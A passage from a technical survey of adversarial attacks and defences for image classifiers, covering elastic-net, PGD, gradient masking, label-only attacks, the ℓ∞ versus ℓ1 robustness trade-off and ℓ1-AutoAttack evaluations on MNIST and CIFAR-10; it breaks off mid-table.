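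Sharma and Chen also conclude that ℓ∞ should not be the only measure of visual distortion. They compared elastic-net and PGD examples with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.8 and judged the elastic-net ones much less distorted. They report that PGD examples have visible noise even at a radius of 0.3, where the attack rarely works.

The strongest form of this argument is about which images the challenge allows. An attacker may change every pixel by 0.3, a total change of 235, which can cover the picture in grey noise. The untargeted elastic-net examples at κ = 10 have an average total change of only 19, equivalent to turning 19 pixels from black to white, but the rules forbid them because a few pixels change by more than 0.3. If people see the elastic-net images as closer to the originals than the noisy ones, the limit allows some conspicuous changes and forbids less conspicuous ones. Where people can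 still read the digit, the forbidden images are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, and PGD training has not made the model resist them.

The visual evidence is weaker than the argument. The main comparison uses elastic-net examples at κ = 10, where 40% of attempts succeed. Reaching success rates of 94.5% and 99.6% takes changes about 1.8 and 3 times as large in ℓ1 norm as those at κ = 10, and the comparison does not include those images. The targeted comparison in the supplement also uses κ = 10, where 27.4% of attempts succeed.

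PGD is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. At a radius of 0.8, it can change every pixel by up to 0.8, and changes of up to 0.5 are enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Sharma and Chen note that at large radii PGD seems to turn a handwritten 1 into a 3. Many of its successes may therefore be images that people would no longer label correctly, which makes its 99.9% success rate hard to interpret. A fairer test would compare elastic-net examples with PGD examples made at a radius where both attacks succeed equally often.

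Equal ℓ∞ size is the right condition for showing that ℓ∞ can rank images badly, but no experiment is needed to show this, because changing one pixel by 0.8 and changing all 784 by 0.8 have the same ℓ∞ size and give clearly different images. It is harder to establish that the successful elastic-net images remain easy to read, and the paper's evidence for this is a handful of pictures and its authors' judgement of them.

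### Evidence from human studies

Later experiments with people support the complaint about ℓ∞ but give no reason to prefer ℓ1. Sen and colleagues asked participants to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just see it. The changes were patterns of very different sizes. The next table converts the median results for a picture of a panda into four norms, on a scale of 0 to 255 per colour value. The ℓ3 norm is the cube root of the sum of cubed changes.

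| Pattern | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| A central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| The whole picture | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |

If a norm matched what people notice, the three values in its column would be equal. The largest ℓ∞ value is about five times the smallest, so ℓ∞ is a poor match, and ℓ1 is far worse, with a ratio of about 285. The scattered pixels are the hardest to see at equal ℓ∞ size, which agrees with Sharma and Chen, but by far the easiest to see at equal ℓ1 size.

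This matters because Sharma and Chen treat the larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of PGD's perturbations as a sign of greater visual distortion, and they suggest adding ℓ1 or ℓ2 to the analysis. Sen and colleagues found that ℓ3 came closest to human judgement over all their photographs and patterns, ahead of three alternatives that are not pixel norms, though it too varied considerably. They studied barely visible changes to photographs, whereas changes to MNIST images are usually plain to see, and the relevant question is whether a person still reads the same digit.

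According to Sen and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter asked people in a 2018 study to classify altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. People could classify two altered versions differently even when both were equally far from the original in ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Distance in these norms can therefore fail to match how people label images, as well as how visible the changes are to them.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also claim that ℓp norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected people's ratings of how faithful adversarial images looked and used the ratings to test fifteen other image fidelity measures as possible replacements.

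*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021), which tests attacks on digit classifiers, remarks that ℓ∞ attacks look more aggressive to human eyes than ℓ1 attacks, but it did not test this with human participants. Sharma and Chen offer the same kind of informal impression.

Shirian and colleagues measured the distance between images with LPIPS and DISTS, two learned metrics. On ImageNet, they found that some ℓ1 attacks produced images closer to the originals by both metrics when a cap on the change to each coordinate forced the attacks to spread their changes. Sparse changes therefore do not always distort an image less. They add that a lower score does not show that a change is invisible to people.

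None of these studies included human labeling of elastic-net and PGD examples from the MNIST experiment. This simple test would determine how many of the reported successes are actually adversarial examples.

### The defenders' reply

Mądry and colleagues had already conceded part of the criticism in their 2017 paper, where they left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research. On that view, the elastic-net examples show why such notions are needed but do not contradict the paper's formula.

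The reply is less effective when applied to ℓ2 robustness, which the 2017 paper did report in a side experiment. Mądry and colleagues attacked the MNIST model with PGD under an ℓ2 limit and reported quite good accuracy even at 4.5, a size they thought could confuse people too. But the untargeted elastic-net examples average 2.64 in ℓ2 size at κ = 10 and 4.19 at κ = 30, and they fool the model on 39.9% and 94.5% of images, respectively. Transferred examples that outdo a white-box attack are a typical sign of gradient masking, so the ℓ2 test probably missed many errors.

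Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defends ℓ∞ on different grounds. He argues that the ball's purpose is to supply labels for new images without asking anyone, on the assumption that an image close enough to a labelled one belongs to the same class. The radius should therefore be as large as that assumption permits. He considers it a misconception that the ball exists to keep changes imperceptible. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and compared the distances within those pairs with the effect of random noise.

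| Pair of images | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 and a 9, the closest pair in ℓ1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in ℓ2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in ℓ∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Measured by ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2, the noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 than some sevens are from nines. Only under ℓ∞ is the noisy 4 closer to the clean 4 than digits of different classes are to each other. Goodfellow explains that an ℓ∞ limit prevents an attacker from erasing or drawing a stroke by concentrating the change on a few pixels.

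Some elastic-net examples may no longer match their original labels. In the untargeted case, their average ℓ1 size is 19.2 at κ = 10, almost the distance between the closest 7 and 9, and 34.3 at κ = 30. Changes this large can turn one genuine digit into another. The attack probably does this rarely, because it chooses pixels for their effect on undefended networks, not on people. But the ℓ1 size doesn't show whether the original label still applies, so the images need to be checked. Images from PGD at 0.8 need the same check, because 0.8 exceeds the ℓ∞ distance of 0.76 between the closest 4 and 9.

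Goodfellow also agrees with the critics that norm balls do not model practical security, and calls them a toy game for basic research. Sharma and Chen are right that a real attacker has no reason to stop at 0.3. But the limit lets researchers score thousands of altered images without a human judge, so a test that drops it has to check that the images still match their labels.

### Reporting a test outside the training set

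Researchers commonly count a defence as broken only when an attack succeeds under the conditions the defence claimed to withstand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner followed this convention when they examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. They circumvented six completely and one partially, each within the original paper's threat model (its stated assumptions about what an attacker may do). By that standard, the elastic-net attack did not break the PGD-trained model, because Sharma and Chen relaxed the competition's constraint. They state this in their abstract, but a reader who sees only the 99.6% success rate could easily miss it.

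In one experiment, untargeted elastic-net examples computed on three undefended networks of the same design fooled a model trained with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on 94.5% of 1,000 MNIST test images. The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, and successful changes averaged 34.3 in ℓ1, 4.19 in ℓ2 and 0.97 in ℓ∞. Nobody independently checked whether people would still give the changed images their original labels.

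Sharma and Chen identified the best β, κ and radius by measuring success on the target model itself. An attacker who could not query the model would have to guess these values, and a poor guess can greatly reduce success. The elastic-net attack's targeted success rate is 27.4% at κ = 10 and 67.2% at κ = 70, with the peak between them. With 1,000 images, random sampling also leaves an uncertainty of about 1.4 percentage points either way around 94.5%, so the untargeted success rates of 99.6% and 99.9% are practically the same.

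Averages over successful examples can mislead too. Suppose one attack fools a model on four images out of ten with an average ℓ1 size of 19, and another fools it on nine with an average of 34. The second attack may have made the same changes to the first four images and larger changes only to the five on which the first attack failed. It would then be the better attack despite its higher average. Reporting the share of images fooled within each of several ℓ1 budgets avoids this problem.

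Such a curve would still describe transferred examples, whose perturbations are often larger than necessary because a high κ pushes the examples well past the source networks' decision boundaries. Finding the smallest sparse change that fools the PGD-trained model requires attacking it directly.

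## Why robustness in one norm fails in another

The first layer of the PGD-trained MNIST model helps explain both why sparse changes fool the model and why direct gradient-based attacks often fail to find them. Mądry and colleagues compared the parameters of two PGD-trained networks, the public and secret models from their challenge, with those of an ordinarily trained network.

### Thresholds in the first layer

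The first layer has 32 filters, each of which would normally combine the values in a small patch of pixels. The PGD-trained networks use only three of them, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight, so it multiplies one pixel by a constant. The bias and ReLU that follow set the output to zero up to a certain pixel value, above which it rises linearly. In effect, the network makes three copies of the image with the faint pixels removed, and the second layer works from them.

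Tramèr and Boneh found that these filters have the form ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)), where x is the pixel's value and α is a positive constant. The outputs of the secret model's three filters are approximately:

| Pixel value | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
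| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where all three filters still output zero. It can lower a white pixel to 0.7, but two of the filters still respond clearly, so the layer's output still differs between ink and background. The other 29 filters have very small weights and pass on little of the change. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise the black pixel to 1, and the three filters then respond exactly as they would to real ink.

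The protection is complete only for pixels that start at zero. A pixel that starts at 0.05 can reach 0.35, where the second filter outputs 0.07. Once the radius exceeds 0.3, every black pixel can pass the lower threshold too, which fits the drop in accuracy described earlier.

PGD training produced these thresholds without anyone specifying them. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. The thresholds are therefore not enough by themselves, and the later layers also have to learn to use the values that pass through them.

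### How the thresholds mask gradients

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that gradient masking can occur because gradients are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended it. One of its examples is a staircase function, where each step is flat, so the slope doesn't indicate the next rise.

A threshold filter creates the same problem. The slope of ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) is zero below 0.3 and α above it. An attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel by multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to the filter's output by the slope of the filter. For a black pixel, the filter's slope is zero, so the gradient is zero no matter how much the loss would rise if the pixel turned white.

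An ℓ2 attack with a radius of 2 can turn four black pixels white, or raise 32 of them to 0.35, but the gradient at the original image gives almost no indication of which pixels to choose. PGD mainly changes pixels where the gradient is usable, which are those in the strokes and along their grey edges. It can make the strokes fainter, but it has little guidance on where to draw new ones. Random starting points rarely help, because a change of ℓ2 size 2 spread over 784 pixels moves each by only about 0.07.

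Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images, using the change PGD had found as one axis and a change found without gradients as the other. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free change, which succeeded, lay at right angles to the direction PGD had explored.

An ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 avoids this difficulty because it cannot push black pixels past the threshold. The loss inside the ball is fairly flat but smooth, and PGD can follow it. Li and colleagues earlier blamed the model's small gradients for the failure of gradient-based ℓ2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would not explain why gradient-based attacks work so well in ℓ∞.

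Sharma and Chen got around the problem differently, by transferring elastic-net examples to this model from undefended networks, whose gradients do indicate which black pixels to brighten.

### Attacks that need no gradients

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested the released PGD-trained model against a broad set of attacks. Two of them, the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image, which can already have many pixels past the thresholds, so it doesn't need a gradient to move them across.

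Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to change as few pixels as possible:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model misclassifies the image.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time and restore each to its original value. Keep the restoration if the label is still wrong, and undo it otherwise.
3. Repeat the second step until no pixel can return to its original value without correcting the label.

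Every pixel that remains changed is necessary, but a different, smaller set might also work. The result is therefore an upper bound on the number of changes needed.

The next table gives the median ℓ2 size, across images, of the change each attack needed to fool a model.

| Attack | Undefended network | PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD under an ℓ2 limit | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, with numerically estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 |
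| Transfer from a substitute network | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |

On the undefended network, PGD and the Boundary Attack needed changes of about the same size. On the PGD-trained model, PGD needed changes more than three times as large as the Boundary Attack did. Even the Pointwise Attack, which does not try to minimise ℓ2 size, did much better than PGD.

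The 2017 paper reported good accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5 because Mądry and colleagues measured it only with PGD, which failed to find adversarial examples that existed within that radius. According to Schott and colleagues, the paper's curve implies that the median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the model is more than 5, while the Boundary Attack gives a median of 1.4.

### Fewer pixels than an undefended network

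Schott and colleagues then took the smallest change that any of their attacks found for each image. They compared the PGD-trained model with an undefended network, a network that first turns every pixel black or white with a cut-off at 0.5, and two versions of a new classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS).

| | Undefended | Binarised | PGD-trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
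| Median pixels changed (ℓ0) | 9 | 11 | 4 | 22 | 36 |
| Median ℓ2 size | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Median ℓ∞ size | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy with up to 12 pixels changed | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |
| Accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |

The PGD-trained model was the weakest against sparse changes. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the undefended network. Salt-and-pepper noise alone fooled it with a median of 13.5 changed pixels, compared with 44. A likely reason is that PGD training never included a stray bright pixel on a black background, so the later layers learned to treat anything that passes the thresholds as ink.

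The PGD-trained model was only slightly better than the undefended one under ℓ2, with a median of 1.4 against 1.1. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, did slightly better than the PGD-trained model under ℓ2 (1.5) and much better on the number of pixels (10).

Schott and colleagues also claim that PGD training performs not much better than binarising the input. Both models have an ℓ∞ median of 0.34, which supports this. At a radius of 0.3, however, the PGD-trained model is correct on 88% of images and the binarised network on 64%, so PGD training helped considerably within the ball it was designed for. The comparison depends heavily on the radius, because the PGD-trained model's accuracy falls from 88% to 50% as the radius grows from 0.30 to 0.34.

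Binarisation does little against ℓ2 attacks because a small change is enough to flip a pixel near the cut-off. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.9 can raise only three fully black pixels to the cut-off of 0.5, but it can flip 81 grey pixels that lie 0.1 away from it.

### Analysis by Synthesis

ABS classifies an image by finding the digit class that could best have produced it. For each class, it trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images of that class from a short list of numbers. Given a new image, ABS searches each class for the list that generates the closest match, trying 8,000 random lists and improving the best one with 50 gradient steps. It then predicts the class with the best score, which depends mainly on the squared ℓ2 distance between the image and its match, with a penalty for unusual lists. Binary ABS first binarises the image at 0.5.

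This design limits how fast the scores can change. Suppose the closest 7 that ABS can generate is an ℓ2 distance of 3 from an image of a seven, and the closest 9 is 6 away. A change of size ε can raise the first distance to at most 3 + ε and cut the second to no less than 6 − ε. If the penalties are equal, no change smaller than 1.5 can make the 9 a better match. With the full calculation, Schott and colleagues obtained an average lower bound of 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. These bounds assume that the search finds the closest match in every class.

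Neither ABS nor Binary ABS is robust in all three norms. ABS does best under ℓ2 but is correct on only 8% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Binary ABS is strong under ℓ0 and ℓ∞, but its accuracy under ℓ2 is close to that of the PGD-trained model.

Schott and colleagues warn that ABS's search prevents attackers from computing exact gradients, which could give the model an unfair advantage. They used numerically estimated gradients and designed an ABS-specific attack that moves the image step by step towards the best match from another class. They also released the trained model for others to test.

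Later work has not settled whether ABS is as robust as first reported. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) copies the ABS figures from Schott and colleagues and treats them as upper bounds. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeats that ABS does well under ℓ0 and ℓ2 but poorly under ℓ∞. Neither adds an independent attack, so the figures still depend on tests by the team that built the model. Scaling is a more definite limitation, since ABS needs a separate network and a separate search for every class, and it reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment.

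### A second ℓ∞-trained model

Tramèr and Boneh trained their own MNIST models using the network design of Mądry and colleagues. They trained one model on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, another on ℓ1 changes of up to 10, and a third on ℓ2 changes of up to 2. They then attacked each model under each of the three limits, using 1,000 test images. Their ℓ1 version of PGD, called SLIDE, changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. SLIDE and PGD took 100 steps from each of 40 starting points.

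| Accuracy under | Ordinary model | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ1-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ℓ∞ attacks | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1: SLIDE (gradients) | 13.0% | 66.9% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1: Pointwise (labels only) | 72.1% | 15.0% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| All ℓ1 attacks | 12.4% | 12.1% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| ℓ2: PGD (gradients) | 11.0% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 74.7% |
| ℓ2: Carlini–Wagner (gradients) | 10.4% | 78.4% | 52.0% | 74.5% |
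| ℓ2: Boundary (labels only) | 31.0% | 14.0% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| All ℓ2 attacks | 8.5% | 11.3% | 50.6% | 71.8% |
| All attacks in all norms (union accuracy) | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Under the two gradient-based ℓ2 attacks alone, the ℓ∞-trained model appears about 78% robust. The label-only Boundary Attack lowers this figure to 14.0%, and all three attacks together lower it to 11.3%. The results under ℓ1 are similar. For the other three models, the gradient-based attacks find more errors than the label-only attacks, as expected when the gradients are informative.

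Once the evaluation includes label-only attacks, the ℓ∞-trained model is about as vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes as the ordinary one. The differences, 0.3 and 2.8 percentage points, are small for a sample of 1,000 images. When an attacker can choose among the three norms for each image, the ℓ∞-trained model has a union accuracy of 6.8%.

Another team's ℓ∞-trained MNIST model had the same weakness. It classified 18.2% of images correctly under the Boundary Attack, compared with 81.4% for an ℓ2-trained model, according to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

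Gradient masking hides this weakness but does not cause it, because an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network also fails against sparse changes, even though gradient-based attacks work well on it. Schott and colleagues say that the MNIST model "overfits" the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the model has the robustness it was trained to have.

In the table, the ℓ∞-trained model has a higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD (78.1%) than the model trained on that attack (74.7%). It also has a lower training loss against first-order ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained model could therefore have reduced its loss further by learning thresholds and masking its gradients, but training produced a model with a higher loss that is actually far more robust. Low loss under a gradient-based attack does not prove robustness, even when the attack uses the intended norm.

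### When ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both kinds of change. Their example has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature, and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with high probability and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

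Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features with means of 0.02y, and the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 200y to −200y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature barely changes, from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, but it can instead use its whole budget to change the strong feature from 1 to −1.

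| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ radius 0.04 | ℓ1 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |

These two classifiers resemble the linear pair described earlier, one with evenly spread weights and the other with a single large weight. The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If the ℓ∞ radius is twice the size of the weak features' mean and the ℓ1 radius is 2, the accuracies under the two attacks cannot add up to more than 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 reaches that total, with 50% accuracy under each attack.

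The proof compares two attacked examples. Take an example with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker reverse its weak features, so that they point towards −1 while the strong feature points towards +1. Then take an example with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse its strong feature. Its strong feature now also points towards +1 and its weak ones towards −1, with exactly the same probability distribution as in the first example. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so raising its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. The same argument applies with the signs reversed. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, apart from ℓ2, which is its own dual.

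The theorem does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable for images, because its data are far simpler than real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current models rely on superficial statistics that resemble the features in the theorem's toy data.

The result also depends on the radii. If the ℓ∞ radius in the example is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the sum of the weak features still classifies correctly 84.1% of the time under ℓ∞ attack and 97.6% under ℓ1 attack, so one classifier resists both. MNIST does not appear to be an extreme case either. A model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against attacks in several norms at once kept 71.7% accuracy under their ℓ∞ attacks and 62.6% under their ℓ1 attacks. Stronger attacks could lower both figures, but their sum is well above 100%.

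### A checklist for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of nine defences, lists five common signs of masked gradients. Many researchers then took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the paper had warned that the list might not cover every case.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network, shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with a radius of 4/255. Adding noise to its weights appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%,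 lower than without the defence.

Gradient masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring its extent, because a yes-or-no checklist reveals little about the shape of the loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler cause of overestimated robustness than obfuscated gradients.

The results also apply only to the norm used in the test. The PGD-trained MNIST model looks sound on the main comparisons in ℓ∞ but clearly fails in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, and white-box PGD beats transfer attacks. An evaluator should therefore run the following checks separately for each norm. The first five correspond to the signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Unless stated otherwise, the example figures for these five come from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which tested its own defence at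 an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

1. **Compare one step with many.** An iterative attack should find more errors. Accuracy was 76.81% after one PGD step and 44.83% after 40. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should increase success.
2. **Compare white-box with transfer attacks.** The white-box attack should be stronger. It reduced accuracy to 44.83%, while examples computed on another adversarially trained network reduced it to 70.13%.
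3. **Remove the limit on the change.** Accuracy should fall to 0%, as it did here.
4. **Try random changes where the attack failed.** They should not find errors that the attack missed, and 100,000 random points in the ball found none. For sparse changes, salt-and-pepper noise is a more suitable test.
5. **Increase the radius.** Accuracy should keep falling. It was 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at radii of 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255.
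6. **Average over any randomness.** If the model uses random noise, the attack should average the gradient over many draws before each step. Gradient-free attacks can also fail on such models.
7. **Check that the attack itself worked.** Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, provide six automatic indicators that a gradient-based attack has failed, along with a procedure for fixing the problem.
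8. **Run a gradient-free attack and compare the results image by image.** *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises that there should be very few images on which it succeeds and the gradient-based attack fails. Averages can hide such cases.

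## Testing a trained model with sparse attacks

The elastic-net attack is slow, and it searches for a small change rather than the worst change within a fixed radius. To measure robust accuracy under an ℓ1 limit, researchers have adapted PGD to the ℓ1 ball. The resulting attacks are faster and usually stronger, and they show that ℓ∞-trained models are weak against sparse changes on photographs too.

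### From one coordinate per step to many

PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of a given size. If the gradient with respect to four pixel values is (5, −4, 1, 0.5), this direction is (1, −1, 1, 1) under an ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the total change, it is (1, 0, 0, 0), because the loss rises fastest when all of the change goes to the value with the largest gradient magnitude, as with the linear classifier described earlier.

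Plain ℓ1 PGD therefore changes one coordinate at a time. In 100 steps it can reach at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and training or testing with so few steps would explore little of the ball. Tramèr and Boneh designed Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE) to avoid this. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient, and ignore any value that is already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it further.
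2. Keep only the values with the largest gradients. The usual setting is the top 1%, or 31 values on CIFAR-10.
3. Move each of these by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the movements add up to the step size.
4. Project the total change back onto the ℓ1 ball.

The projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any size that would become negative to zero. If the changes are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the radius is 1, subtracting 0.2 from each leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The elastic-net attack shrinks changes in the same way, but here the radius determines how much to subtract.

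### Taking the pixel range into account

SLIDE projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that this order wastes part of the attacker's budget. The allowed perturbations are the part of the ℓ1 ball inside the pixel range, so the attack should project onto that set directly.

For example, two pixels might have original values of 0.8 and 0.2, with an ℓ1 radius of 0.6. If a gradient step moves them to 1.8 and 0.8, the changes are 1.0 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.5 from each change, leaving 0.5 and 0.1. The first pixel would then be 1.3, so clipping it to 1 reduces its change to 0.2. The total change is now 0.3, half the allowed radius.

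The exact projection limits the first change to 0.2 from the outset, because the pixel has no more room, and subtracts only 0.2 from the second. The changes are then 0.2 and 0.4, which use the whole budget. Finding how much to subtract requires sorting the values, so the exact projection takes about as long as the projection onto the ball alone. In simulations by Croce and Hein, the approximate version ended up far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do. Using the exact projection also improved SLIDE.

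The pixel range also changes the steepest step. No value can move by more than 1, so an attacker with a budget of 12 cannot use it all on one value. The best linear step pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are random, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, and the step changes about 25 values. Tramèr and Boneh introduced updating many coordinates at once for speed, and the pixel range gives a theoretical reason to do it as well. But the right number of coordinates depends on the image and its gradient, whereas SLIDE fixes it in advance.

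### ℓ1-APGD and ℓ1-AutoAttack

ℓ1-APGD adjusts both the number of values it updates and its step size. It starts by updating 20% of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10, with a step size equal to the radius. In a 100-step run, it reviews both settings every four steps:

- The new number of values to update is the number changed in the best adversarial image so far, divided by 1.5.
- If this number is less than 95% of the previous one, the step size returns to its starting value and the search restarts from the best image. Otherwise, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius.

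Suppose the best image so far differs from the original in 600 values. The attack updates 400 values in the next steps, far fewer than 614, so the step size stays at 12. Much later, the best image may differ in 36 values at two reviews in a row. The attack then updates 24 values both times, and at the second review it reduces the step size from 12 to 8. As the search continues, the attack updates fewer values and takes smaller steps.

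The stronger version of the attack also starts outside the permitted set. It spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the permitted radius and the next 30% in one with twice that radius, then uses the true radius for the rest. After each of the first two stages, it projects the image onto the next smaller ball. This helps because the images with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges of the ℓ1 ball, which are hard to reach from inside but lie in the interior of a larger ball.

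ℓ1-AutoAttack combines four attacks, as the ℓ∞ version does. It runs ℓ1-APGD five times on cross-entropy and five times on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps per run, and adds the ℓ1 version of FAB. The fourth attack is a Square Attack with 5,000 queries, adapted to ℓ1. It makes each random square three times stronger than the usual rule would and then projects the image onto the permitted set, which makes the changes sparser.

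### Comparison with the elastic-net attack

Croce and Hein tested these attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ1 radius of 12. The table gives robust accuracy for five of their twelve networks.

| Network | Elastic-net, 900 steps | Elastic-net, 9,000 steps | SLIDE, 1,000 steps | ℓ1-APGD, 100 steps | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | 64.6% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
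| ℓ2-trained | 40.3% | 36.4% | 30.6% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| ℓ∞-trained, extra unlabelled images | 25.1% | 26.2% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 14.5% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| ℓ∞ defence with masked gradients | 44.9% | 34.4% | 22.5% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

On nine of the twelve networks, ℓ1-APGD with 100 steps finds more errors than the elastic-net attack with 9,000 steps. ℓ1-AutoAttack lowers accuracy further than the elastic-net attack on all twelve, by 2.6 to 17.9 percentage points. The difference is smallest for networks whose training included ℓ1 perturbations. For ℓ∞-trained networks, robust accuracy measured with the elastic-net attack alone can be two or three times as high as when measured with a better attack.

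The full ensemble also takes less computation than you might expect, because it stops attacking an image once one attack has succeeded. On an ℓ∞-trained network, Scionis and colleagues counted 667 forward or backward passes per image. The elastic-net attack with 9,000 steps needs about 18,000.

For the network in the last row of the table, ℓ1-APGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by more than a factor of two. Two other gradient-based attacks left accuracy at 78.9% and 74.5%, close to the 79.4% on unaltered images, while the Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.2%. ℓ1-AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. It left the network trained with ℓ1-APGD at 60.3% accuracy, but the worst case over five other attacks was 59.7%. Croce and Hein suspect that this network had overfitted slightly to the attack used in its training.

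Several published claims did not survive the stronger tests.

| Defence | Training | Published ℓ1 accuracy | Under ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
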